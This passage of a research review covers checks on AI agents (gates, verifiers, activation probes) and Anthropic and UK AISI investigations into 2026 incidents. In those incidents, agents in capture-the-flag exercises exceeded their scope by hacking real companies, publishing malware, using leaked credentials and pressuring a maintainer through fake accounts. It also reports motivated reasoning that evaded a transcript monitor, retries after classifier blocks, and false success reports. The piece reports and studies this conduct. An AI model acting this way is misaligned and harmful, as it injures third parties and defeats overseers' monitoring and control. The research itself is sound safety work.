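A simpler check did more to help agents recover. The researchers gave agents documentation for nine real public APIs with one filter name slightly wrong. Each API silently ignored the unknown filter and returned a count that was too high. When the harness rejected any parameter missing from the API's published list, correct answers rose from 3.5% to 70.8%. The full SilentGuard did no better. The rejection made the error visible, so agents could look for the right name.

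Some faults satisfy the identity. On six fault types that the researchers wrote after finishing the method, the harness reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%. A catalogue that counted everything in cases of twelve would also satisfy the identity, because dividing every number by twelve leaves the sum correct. To catch that error, the wholesaler needs a source that doesn't depend on the tool, such as a delivery note.

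### Rules that block an action

Other checks examine what the agent is about to do. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied an airline service whose tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that company policy forbids. They wrote four gates, small programs that read the database before a change and reject the change if it breaks a rule. With these gates, the success rate of gpt-4o-mini, an old and inexpensive model, rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave nearly the same gain. In a smaller test, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%.

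Gates can protect an agent that believes a false claim. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents without gates solved it at most once in 16 attempts, while agents with gates solved it every time because the gate checked the booking record rather than the conversation.

A program can apply a rule consistently even when the rule is bad. The cancellation gate blocked 161 actions, all correctly, but only two of the baggage gate's 42 blocks were correct. Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with nearly all the improvement, although removing it from a larger set of five gates lowered success by only about two points. Part of the benefit may come from the explanation given with each rejection. A blocked agent also may not find another way to complete the task. In one task, the agent kept running into the same gate and failed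 all five attempts.

The wholesaler could add a gate that rejects any order that would bring a product's stock above 500 bottles. But if the gate reads the current stock from the same tool, it will also count 40 cases as 40 bottles and approve the order for 460.

### Choosing among several runs

If an agent sometimes succeeds, a verifier can try to pick out the successful run. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare complete runs in pairs and score each one. An ordinary model judge keeps only its most probable score, which left 26.7% of comparisons tied. The new method averages over the whole distribution,

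R = Σ p(v) × v

where p(v) is the probability the model gives to score v, on a scale with 20 levels. A judge that is torn between 15 and 16 can thus still separate two similar runs.

With five GPT-5.5 runs per task on Terminal-Bench V2, this selection raised success from 83.1% to 86.5%. A perfect selector would have reached 92.1%, so the verifier achieved a little over a third of the possible improvement. In one example, both agents had to speed up a database query without changing its output. The successful agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the outputs. The other gave up waiting and tested against an altered copy of the database. Over 100 repeated evaluations, an ordinary judge scored the two runs equally 88 times, while the verifier preferred the successful one 77 times.

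Scoring the same pair repeatedly reduces random variation but doesn't remove a consistent bias in the verifier. The method also ranks runs against each other, so if all five order 460 bottles, it will still select one of them. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) applies selection earlier, by having a model choose among several proposed actions at every turn. Only the chosen action affects the environment. Turn-level selection reduced malformed calls and loops on failed commands.

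### Costs and prior knowledge

The studies use different tasks, so the figures below describe each check but don't rank them.

| Check | Extra cost | False alarms or wrong choices | What it must know in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among three runs | Two more runs | Withheld about 33% of correct answers (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | Which differences between runs matter |
| Monitoring model | 6.4 model calls per run | 39 of 118 vetoes hit correct answers in the early version | Common faults and how to recompute an answer |
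| SilentGuard's count check | Up to six queries per filtered count | None on the fault-free count queries | An identity that every correct result satisfies |
| Gates | Database reads | From 0% to 95% of blocks, depending on the gate | The exact rule and a reliable record to check |
| Verifier over five runs | Four more runs and many scoring calls | Preferred the failed run in 23 of 100 evaluations of one pair | Criteria for a successful run |

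If only one result in 100 were wrong, about one in 18 alarms from the judge given the extra queries would be correct. An exact identity avoids most of this problem, but many tools don't have one.

Repeating work can also do damage. Dip and colleagues tested a harness that sent every call twice and kept the second response. On faults that affected only the first call, its task success rate was 60.4%, compared with 47.6% for SilentGuard. It did not help with lasting faults, and it repeated bookings, payments or messages an average of 2.36 times per run. The wholesaler can safely read the stock twice, but would need five separate copies of the ordering system to run the whole job five times.

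The simplest check for the wholesaler would be a program that compares each response with the tool's documented fields and units. It would stop at product eleven because the "unit" field is new. If the update had not added a field, the program could check one in every few counts against a recent delivery note. Either way, the agent's instructions should allow it to leave a product unordered and say why.

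## Reading signs of error inside the model

A tester often can't tell from an agent's output whether the agent noticed a wrong result. With an open-weight model, the tester can also examine the activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes for every token. In the wholesaler example, the activations might distinguish a count in cases from a count in bottles even while the agent orders 460 bottles.

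### Training a linear probe

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes activations as its input. To build one for the stock tool, the tester would collect many runs in which the tool counts bottles and many in which it counts cases. The tester would label each run and record one layer's activations at the last token of the tool's result. The probe turns these numbers, x_1 to x_d, into a probability:

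p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w_1 x_1 + … + w_d x_d + b))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until p is high for the runs in cases and low for the runs in bottles. The model itself doesn't change. The tester does the same for other layers, picks the best one, and measures its AUROC on runs not used for training or for choosing the layer.

A high AUROC shows that the activations contain information that separates the two kinds of run, but the model may not use that information. Researchers can test whether it does by steering the model (shifting its activations in a chosen direction while it runs) and checking whether its output changes.

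G. and Lindsey found both cases in Llama-3.1-70B. The activations tracked how uncertain the model was about its next token, but steering them to represent more or less uncertainty barely changed it. The activations also tracked how surprising the latest input token was. Shifting them towards their average for surprising tokens made the next prediction less certain, and shifting them towards their average for expected tokens made it more certain. So the model encodes how surprising its input is, and this affects what it writes next.

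### Detecting a corrupted answer

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, tested whether probes can detect an error that a model has built on. They generated 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps, then made versions in which one of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The wrong answer was one too high, ten times too large, in the wrong unit, the result of the wrong operation, or a percentage taken from the wrong base. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, one both with and without reasoning. All scores below are AUROCs.

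| Model | Probe: earlier answer corrupted | Best surface signal: earlier answer corrupted | Same probe: final answer spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.985 | 0.574 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.997 | 0.622 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.994 | 0.587 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.993 | 0.637 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 0.989 | 0.694 | 0.50 |

The surface signals came from the probabilities of the tokens the models wrote, such as their entropy. The models' stated confidence was no better. It was nearly always very high or very low, and answers at the two extremes were wrong about equally often.

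Versions of the same problem look alike, so a probe could score well by recognising problems from its training data. When Goel and colleagues kept all versions of a problem together in either the training or the test data, AUROC changed by at most 0.003. They also trained probes on four kinds of error and tested them on the fifth. AUROC stayed above 0.91 whichever kind they left out, so the probes hadn't just learned features specific to each kind of error.

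The last column shows how well the probe's score predicted which corrupted problems the model would get wrong after solving the clean version. Its predictions were close to chance, but this doesn't show that the activations lack the information. The researchers had trained the probe to give every corrupted problem a high score, and they don't report a probe trained on the final outcome. There were also few failures to predict. Without reasoning, the models solved only 23–31% of the clean problems, and the corruption lowered this by no more than 8 percentage points.

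### Whether the probe detects an error or only a number

A probe might detect a wrong number because the number is part of the text, even if the model never registers it as wrong. One result from Goel and colleagues supports this objection. When they averaged the activations over the whole prompt, a probe on the embedding layer already reached an AUROC of about 0.91. That layer only looks up a fixed list of numbers for each token, before the network has combined information between tokens, so the average reflects only which tokens are in the prompt. The network hasn't processed anything at that layer, contrary to the researchers' suggestion that it had already processed the corruption.

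The results at the last token fit the same explanation. The embedding layer scores exactly 0.5 there, and the next layer scores about 0.9, roughly the same as the list of tokens. One layer is enough to gather information about other tokens, but probably not to redo the arithmetic. The rise to 0.99 in deeper layers could come from comparing the number with the calculation.

The best evidence that the model recognizes errors comes from answers that were one too high, since 43 in place of 42 is not obviously wrong. Probes not trained on this kind of error still detected it with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But the problems draw their numbers from fixed lists, so correct results may tend to be rounder than the wrong ones, and the probes could be detecting that instead.

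A stricter test would make the same text correct in one transcript and wrong in another. If nothing has entered or left the warehouse, a count of 300 is correct if the earlier count was 300 and wrong if it was 480. If each number is correct as often as it is wrong, the probe can succeed only by using the relation between the two counts.

### Acting on the alarm

Goel and colleagues then used the probe to trigger one of three responses. The harness could ask the model to recheck, have it redo the earlier answer, or sample four continuations and keep the one whose activations looked least corrupted. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-3B on 65 problems.

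| Response | Wrong final answers corrected | Correct final answers broken |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a recheck | 0 | 0 |
| Redo the earlier answer | 21 | 16 |
| Choose among four samples | 4 | 1 |

Redoing the earlier answer produced the largest net gain, but it made almost as many correct answers wrong as it corrected. It worked best for wrong units, where it corrected seven answers and made one wrong, though each kind of error had only 9 to 16 problems. Choosing among samples was safer but took about ten times as much computation. On Llama-3.1-8B, it corrected four answers and made none wrong.

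The probe fired on 96–100% of the corrupted problems, so it couldn't pick out those where the model needed help. After the model redid the earlier answer, the probe fired on only 32–39%, but accuracy didn't rise to match. This suggests many wrong answers had other causes, as expected from models that also fail most of the clean problems.

### Correct answers behind wrong outputs

A probe can also predict the right answer. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B sums such as 652 + 185 and read its activations at the equals sign. One set of probes predicted the first digit the model was about to write, and another predicted the first digit of the true sum. The best probes in each set reached about 90% accuracy or more in the later layers. Half the model's answers in the data were wrong, so the best probes for the true digit must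 have predicted it correctly in roughly 80% or more of those cases. Detectors that predicted whether the model's digit was right also exceeded 90% accuracy.

These probes might have been doing the addition themselves. To check, Sun and colleagues used probes to recover the two numbers being added from an early layer, and got each digit right 88–100% of the time. Yet probes couldn't recover the sum from the early layers, which suggests that these probes relied on computation the model did later. The check isn't conclusive, because later layers may hold the two numbers in a form that is easier to add. The researchers conclude only that the activations contain partial, noisy information about the correct result.

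The detectors, trained on bare sums, were also about 85% accurate on addition steps in word problems. The harness then asked the model to redo each flagged step. The best wording of this request corrected 21 of 178 wrong steps (11.8%), and nearly all of the 22 correct steps flagged by mistake stayed correct. Since the model was unlikely to do better on a second try, sending the flagged sums to a calculator would probably have helped more.

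Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, studied a task with no arithmetic. The prompt assigns a word to one key, then a different word to another key, with filler text after each, and asks for the first word. With 256 tokens in each filler passage, Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly in 20% of trials. When it chose a wrong word from the roughly 50 candidates, a probe on the final layer recovered the right one 74% of the time, compared with 2% by chance.

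With 512 tokens of filler, the probe's accuracy fell to 39%, so in some of these failures the model may have lost the information rather than failed to use it. Restating the correct pairing every 128 tokens raised the number of correct trials at 1,024 tokens from 0 to 399 out of 400. A harness could restate the unit of a stock count in the same way, but only if the unit had already been identified as important. Karim and colleagues also describe controls that insert irrelevant or wrong reminders, but report no results for them.

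The models in this task often favoured the more recent word. That would hurt an agent that needs an instruction from early in the transcript, but it might help an agent whose tool has changed, because it should then rely on the latest result.

### Conflicts during long reasoning

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, distinguish conflict in the input from conflict that affects the reasoning. They gave three models problems in which a picture, the text and the model's learned knowledge disagreed. A language model then marked the passages where the reasoning relied on incompatible facts. These passages appeared in 78–90% of the responses, depending on the model, so contradictory input didn't always lead to contradictory reasoning.

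Probes detected these passages token by token with AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.99. But at the threshold used in a more detailed breakdown, they missed 46.6% of the conflict tokens and flagged 11.3% of the others. At those rates, if 5% of tokens belong to a conflict, only about one in five flags is correct. Adding up the signals over a whole response identified the type of conflict much more reliably, so a harness shouldn't raise an alarm over a single token.

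Tang and colleagues also found it much easier to steer a model towards the source it already favoured than towards the other. If this holds for agents, a model that favours its memory over a tool's output may be hard to correct by steering, even when a probe detects the conflict.

### Probes in agents

Aghzal and colleagues also used a probe to steer their web agent away from page elements that didn't exist. This corrected 85% of the invalid actions but made 7% of the valid ones invalid. At those rates, invalid actions would fall from 32.6% of the total to about 10%. If only 5% had been invalid to begin with, the same steering would raise the share to about 7%. Steering reduces invalid actions only when more than about 8% of actions would otherwise be invalid, unless the harness limits it to actions that the probe flags.

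The probe also depended on how the prompt listed the available actions. When the researchers replaced a JSON list with a numbered one, both the probe's predictions and the steering became much worse, though the actions were the same. A harness can catch this error without a probe by checking in code whether the action is on the list.

A false report of success is harder to check with a program. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, trained probes to predict such reports in three open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They gave agents tasks made impossible by, for example, a broken file reader or a missing download, along with similar tasks that worked. People labelled each final report on an impossible task as an honest admission of failure or a false claim of success. The probe combined activations from the first step, the last few steps, and the moment before the agent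 wrote its report:

z = [h_1; weighted mean of the last k steps before the report; h_T]

Here h_t is the activation at step t, T is the final step, k is two or three, and later steps get more weight. The probe's AUROC was 0.91–0.93, compared with 0.83–0.84 for the best language-model judge on each model. About a quarter of the probe's alarms were false.

These scores need some adjustment because every false report came from an impossible task and every success from a solvable one. A probe that only recognised impossible tasks would score about 0.82 on this mixture. MCAIR scored higher, so it must also have separated some false reports from honest admissions. If the test data had the same mixture, its AUROC on the impossible tasks alone was at least 0.75 to 0.83, depending on the model. Part of that score could still come from recognising the type of task, since agents admitted failure much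 more often on some types than on others.

When the risk score exceeded 0.5, the harness prompted the agent to check whether it had obtained the evidence it needed, and to say so if it had not. The table gives the percentage of false reports on impossible tasks.

| Model | Prompt | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | "Don't give up" | 80.9 | 19.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Neutral | 73.6 | 16.4 |
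| Qwen3-8B | Report limitations | 33.1 | 9.8 |
| Gemma3-12B | "Don't give up" | 57.9 | 18.4 |
| Gemma3-12B | Neutral | 57.9 | 19.3 |
| Gemma3-12B | Report limitations | 37.7 | 14.0 |

The drop is large, but Xu and colleagues didn't compare it with the drop from giving the same instruction in every run or at random times, so the detailed instruction could account for much of the effect. They also tested the correction only on impossible tasks, so it might make agents say they hadn't completed work that they had.

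The probe predicts a report from activations recorded before the agent writes it, and never checks the report. In one case, the agent admitted in its last revision that it had created no summary, but the risk score was still 0.77. In another, the agent named an ingredient that it hadn't found in the required file, and the score was only 0.0004.

### From arithmetic to tool results

The training method and the controls carry over to tools, but a trained probe may not. In MCAIR, probes for Qwen3-8B that had never seen web-search tasks scored 0.50 on them, no better than guessing. With four labelled examples for each prompt and type of outcome, they reached 0.84. Probes transferred much better to PDF-reading tasks, scoring 0.90 without any examples.

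A probe trained on a model's own arithmetic may also fail on tool output because the text comes from a different source. G. and Lindsey compared Llama's activations in conversations containing its own answers with its activations in otherwise similar conversations containing another model's answers. The directions that tracked surprise and uncertainty in one set of conversations were almost unrelated to those in the other. G. and Lindsey didn't test transcripts that alternate between an agent's text and tool results, so a tester should train the probe on such transcripts.

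Unlike a wrong sum, a wrong stock count may leave no clue in the transcript, and then the activations can't reveal the error either. A probe is more likely to detect the error if the transcript includes the "unit: case" field or an earlier count that conflicts with the wrong one.

Users of commercial models usually can't run probes because providers don't give them access to activations. Developers can examine their own models, as Anthropic has done in some of its incident investigations.

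For the wholesaler, a script that checks units would be a simpler way to catch the error. A probe is more useful for finding out why the agent ordered 460 bottles. If the probe passes the stricter test and still separates contradictory counts from ordinary ones, the information reached the model, and the developer should look at how the agent uses it. A low score is weaker evidence that the information is missing, because the probe may have the wrong form. Sun and colleagues found that in Gemma, a probe placing the digits 0 to 9 along a straight line recovered almost nothing, while one placing them around a circle was right about 90% of the time.

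## Investigating incidents in which agents misread their surroundings

After a real incident, an investigator must work out what the agent registered from only the transcript and the damage, whereas a tester who injects a fault already knows which result was wrong. In 2026, Claude models attacked real systems and people while taking part in cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, have both published detailed investigations.

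### An order of work

For each action, the investigator first records what the agent had received, what it said it believed, and what it did. What the agent had received is the text that reached the model after any cuts or summaries by the harness. Comparing these records shows when the first contradictory observation arrived and how the agent responded. In the wholesaler's case, the agent could have placed the same wrong order after any of three different responses.

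| Response | In the stock example | What to find out next |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to notice | The agent never mentions "unit: case" and orders 460 | Whether the field reached the model, and whether a fresh copy spots it |
| Explaining away | It writes that the field must be a display error and orders 460 | Whether any evidence would change its reading |
| Noticing but continuing | It writes that the count is in cases and orders 460 | What else it believes that makes the order seem right |

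The transcript alone often can't settle which response occurred, so Anthropic used four methods in *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (September 2026).

| Method | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Read the agent's reasoning | The reasons it gave at the time | It may leave out its real reasons |
| Pause a copy and question it | Doubts it didn't volunteer | The wording of the question affects the answer |
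| Edit the transcript and resample | Whether a piece of evidence changes the action | Earlier harmful actions stay in the transcript, and simulated results may be unrealistic |
| Interpret the activations | Information missing from the text | The tools can produce false explanations |

Anthropic trusts the first two methods most because researchers have the most experience interpreting their results. But both depend on the model knowing why it acted and reporting the reason honestly, while resampling does not. Language models graded many of the outputs, so Anthropic has more confidence in differences between conditions than in any single percentage.

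### Knowing that the target was real

Anthropic's assessment covers four incidents. In each, the model was playing capture the flag, an exercise in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. The instructions also didn't list which systems were in scope.

Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the data in the practice system. It then came across a real company with almost the same name as the exercise's fictional one, broke into its application, and downloaded and altered user records. The model had noticed that the website and its users were real, since it described them that way in its reasoning. When Anthropic paused copies of the model during the attack and questioned them, they answered 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that the model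 was authorised to access its system.

To find out which belief mattered, Anthropic added different clues to the transcript and resampled the next steps. The table gives the percentage of replays in which the model acted against the real company.

| Added clue | Only read data | Went further | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9 | 20.8 | 69 |
| A registration record showing a years-old business | 50.0 | 16.7 | 67 |
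| A notice from the company's system that access was not permitted | 20.8 | 2.1 | 23 |
| A note in the user's turn prohibiting access | 0 | 0 | 0 |

More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, as one would expect if the model already believed it, but evidence about permission did. The results suggest that the model assumed it had permission and rarely examined that assumption. Its reasoning questioned who owned the system or had authorised the attack in only 1.5% of replays. When Anthropic asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model always conceded that it had none. An investigator who had tested only evidence that the company was real might have concluded that the model didn't care about harming real companies.

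An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 came closer to failing to notice. It accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the task, but the harness's exit command didn't work. After more failed attempts to stop, it broke into a third party's machine. It considered that it might be attacking someone unrelated to the exercise in only 1% of its reasoning passages, and questioned its authority to do so in none of them. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely than the others, but the broken exit command is a reason to check whether an agent that misread its surroundings had a working way to end the task.

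### Calling the real internet a simulation

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. The model had reached the real internet at about action 30 of 1,881, but its reasoning kept describing what it found there as a simulation, including the security scanners that installed its software.

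Anthropic first tested whether the model could recognise the evidence at all. It showed each tool output from the run to a separate copy of Mythos 5, without the earlier transcript, and asked whether the output came from a real or a simulated system. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as evidence of a real system. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly treated the results as evidence of a real system for only three actions, or about 1%. It treated the results of 72% of actions as part of the simulation and didn't address the question for the other 27%.

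The gap between 79% and 1% probably overstates the bias, mainly because the original agent had read that the exercise was a simulation with no internet access and the copies hadn't. The original agent should therefore have needed stronger evidence to change its mind. The copies also had to answer the question, whereas the original agent could ignore it. This explains little of the gap, because even when the original agent took a position, it judged the evidence to be real less than 2% of the time.

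The question is how much stronger. Suppose an agent is 99% sure at first that its surroundings are simulated, and each result is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After n independent results, the odds that the surroundings are real are

(1/99) × 2^n

These odds pass 1 to 1 after seven results, so a firm starting belief can't by itself justify ignoring hundreds of them. Real tool results aren't independent, however, and the agent can also avoid the conclusion by assuming that the simulation is a perfect replica of the internet. Every result is then equally likely under both hypotheses, so the factor of 2 becomes 1 and no number of ordinary results will change the agent's belief. Mythos 5 reasoned in much this way when it called its surroundings "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment" after finding many real web domains.

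Anthropic then tested whether clearer evidence would change the model's behaviour. It returned to action 58 in the transcript, when the model was still exploring, and action 67, when the model was about to commit to its plan. It added details that made the internet look more real or more simulated, and resampled five turns. At action 67, evidence of a real system raised the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model still acted outside its permitted surroundings in about 45% of replays, whatever evidence it received. At action 58, it did so in 74% to 89% of replays, and the added evidence had no significant effect.

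The model seems to have noticed the possibility but continued anyway. However, the 88% counts replays in which the model mentioned the possibility, and it may not have believed it. Anthropic also asked copies of the model directly whether their actions might affect real people or systems. Pooled over both points, only 17% acknowledged this after evidence of a real system, compared with 10% without it, and the margins of error overlap. The added evidence may have changed what the model mentioned more than what it believed.

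A more explicit statement had a much larger effect. When Anthropic added a line to the tool output saying that the host was on the public internet and was not a replica, Mythos 5 never uploaded the software by its original route. In 22% of these replays, it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. The line may have had more effect because it ruled out the replica explanation, which the other clues had left open. The result also shows that the model's behaviour did depend on whether the target was real, but that it needed far more evidence than it should have.

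### How quickly a reminder loses its effect

Anthropic suspected that Mythos 5 continued partly because it had already started. To test this, Anthropic inserted a reminder in the user's turn that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied how many of the model's turns came between the reminder and the next action.

| Turns after the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
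|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this the momentum effect and found the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 incident and in another involving an internal research model. It suspects momentum also contributed to Mythos 5's biased reading of new evidence. Most of the drop came after a single turn.

The experiment can't show whether the cause was momentum or distance. An instruction may lose influence whenever other text follows it, whatever that text contains. The turns after the reminder also seem to come from the original run, so the transcript showed an agent that had already ignored the reminder. The model would rarely have produced such a transcript itself, since it stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came last. It may have continued the pattern it saw, much as small models copy a failed call that is still in their transcript.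 A tester could separate these explanations by putting neutral turns, such as reading unrelated documentation, between the reminder and the next action.

Under either explanation, the harness should repeat a scope rule just before any action that could cause harm, because a rule given at the start of a long task may have little effect hundreds of actions later. This fits the solution injection result, in which a reminder worked better just after the relevant observation than as a standing instruction. For serious actions, a program that enforces the scope is safer than any reminder.

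### Why Anthropic withdrew its first explanation

Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, was more favourable to the models. It attributed most of the behaviour to a false belief that everything the models could reach was part of the exercise. It described the incidents as closer to a failure of the harness and operations than of the models' alignment, meaning how reliably they act as intended. By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

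In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. By then it had the results from the isolated outputs and edited transcripts, and evidence that Claude's stated belief depended on more than the facts.

One sign was that the model's answers changed during the run. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, about 88% of paused copies acknowledged that their actions might affect real systems. By action 250 the share had fallen to about 15%, and it was near zero when the model published the software, even though the evidence for a real internet had grown. The share later jumped to about 40%, after the harness summarised the transcript for the second time. A summary contains no new facts about the outside world, so the jump suggests that the way the history was written affected the answer.

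The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. Copies acknowledged possible harm in 27% of cases when Anthropic described the question as a private note, and in 13% otherwise. When copies admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why they were continuing, 56% withdrew the admission and only 7% stopped or limited their actions. In one example, the model first put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered it to 1–2% or less when challenged.

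Anthropic argues that at least one of two contradictory answers can't be an honest report of the model's belief. However, a model with no settled belief could give contradictory answers, each reflecting the latest question. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading. The September account is therefore compatible with a sincere false belief. In that account, unlike the July one, the model reached the belief through biased reasoning, made no systematic attempt to test it, and acted recklessly given the evidence.

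The activations provide only weak evidence that the model had unspoken doubts. Anthropic used one tool that turns activations into written explanations and another that measures how closely activations resemble those that usually precede a given word. For 44 of the 234 actions (19%) in which the model's reasoning called its surroundings simulated, the first tool produced an explanation suggesting they were real. The second found words of uncertainty, such as "perhaps", slightly more strongly represented in passages about a simulation (11.6% of positions) than in matched text (8.2%). However, the first tool can invent explanations, and even an accurate one might describe the real web page in the transcript rather than what the model concluded about it. As with linear probes, information can also be present in the activations without the model using it.

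The July account also described as encouraging the behaviour of the internal research model, which attacked a real company but stopped by itself after recognising the company's name. When Anthropic resampled the run from that point, the model backed away within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. It never did so when Anthropic used a fictional company's name, and always did when Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the surroundings were real. The real name therefore seems to have mattered, but it was lucky that the model stopped in the original run.

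This model had tried harder than Mythos 5 to find out where it was. It spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was in a sealed replica. Copies that saw the evidence from this period piece by piece judged 66% of it to be real, compared with 31% in the original reasoning. When Anthropic pointed out the one-sided treatment and asked whether it was biased, every answer included an admission of at least some bias. The question was leading, so these admissions may partly have been agreement with the questioner.

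Anthropic got much better results when it added an instruction that this model could end the task without penalty if a fault had made the task impossible. When its original target went offline, the model then gave up within four turns in every replay. Permission to report failure had also helped agents that received wrong counts from a faulty database.

### AISI's replay

A separate incident occurred in July 2026 during AISI's own tests, for which AISI had deliberately left internet access on. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs with several models. Nine of those ten were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious run, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026)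 reports that this caused no real-world harm.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed this run from just before the model submitted the code. They had the harness summarise the history as it normally would, edited the summary, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another model simulated the tool results, so no action reached the internet.

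The original summary had described the real people as "personas", which turned the model's mistaken guess into a statement of fact that the model would later read. The researchers replaced such words with neutral ones in every replay, then added as many as 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the model was on the live internet.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 would more often than not correctly say, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its behaviour didn't change. Even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 replays, counting preparations as well as completed actions. It mostly stopped only when the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it still continued in three of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate of continuing could plausibly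 be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one plain line always stopped the original route. The position of the information may explain the difference. Anthropic's line was in the latest tool output, while AISI's clarifications were scattered through a long summary that still listed next steps for the attack. The attack was also further along in AISI's replay. Neither study tested these differences directly, but a tester could measure the effect of position by moving the same sentence from the summary to the latest tool output.

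The gap between answers and actions wasn't limited to Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in this comparison, including GPT-5.6 Sol, often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm a real person. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never continued it. However, when Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

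An agent can know something when asked but not consider it during a task. The models explicitly reasoned about real-world harm in 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked. In many of the other attack runs, they may never have considered it, which is closer to failing to notice a danger than to deliberately ignoring it.

The best evidence of explaining away comes from questions the researchers asked Mythos 5 after every turn. Even with all 16 clarifications, it increasingly answered that the maintainer was simulated as the attack went on. A separate model judged whether the new tool results supported a link between the maintainer and the exercise. It found evidence against a link in 18 of 25 runs, no clear evidence in six, and evidence for a link in one. In most runs, Mythos 5's stated belief therefore moved away from the evidence.

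Järviniemi and colleagues also identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited the project's instruction file for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was simulated. Human programmers use such files too, so the file is about equally likely to be there whether the maintainer is real or simulated. In another argument, which was circular, the model reasoned that the exercise must be solvable, so the only route it had found must be the intended one.

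Every invalid argument favoured the conclusion that let the model continue, namely that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers take this as evidence of motivated reasoning. But the maintainer was real, and a true conclusion is easier to reach without invalid arguments. A stronger test would reverse the incentive by giving the model a task it could complete only if the maintainer were real. If the invalid arguments then favoured a real maintainer, the model's goal must be influencing its reasoning. If they still favoured a simulated one, the model may just generally tend to assume that it is in a simulation.

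Both organisations have asked METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, to examine their incidents. Its agreement with Anthropic runs for an initial eight weeks and gives it access to transcripts and to staff who may share confidential information. METR doesn't appear to have published its findings yet. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a METR review published in October, is based solely on Anthropic's August risk report.

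### Monitors, training and newer models

An agent that explains away evidence can also mislead its monitors. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts after the fact, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the agent's reasoning led it to treat the surroundings as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. An investigator should therefore have at least one reviewer judge the actions without reading the agent's explanations. For the research model, though, the reasoning revealed the harm, so a monitor that never reads reasoning would miss other cases.

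Blocking single actions may not be enough either. A classifier that Anthropic uses in its coding product would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions. In a small number of replays, Mythos 5 often responded to a block by trying a similar action, which was also blocked. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after a block. The classifier would have blocked only 7% of the research model's actions, perhaps because the run looked like an ordinary exercise.

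Anthropic didn't find a definite cause of the bias in Mythos 5's training. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest acts by correctly noting that a website or application was simulated. Such episodes might have taught it to assume a simulation whenever it was unsure. These justifications became less common during training, which makes it less likely that training rewarded them.

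The evidence for a remedy is better. Anthropic now considers it a mistake to have left some tasks out of the training for the final version of Mythos 5, including impossible ones that reward the model for accepting failure. A version trained with a wider set of such tasks averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Training on impossible tasks also taught a small tool-using model to decline them.

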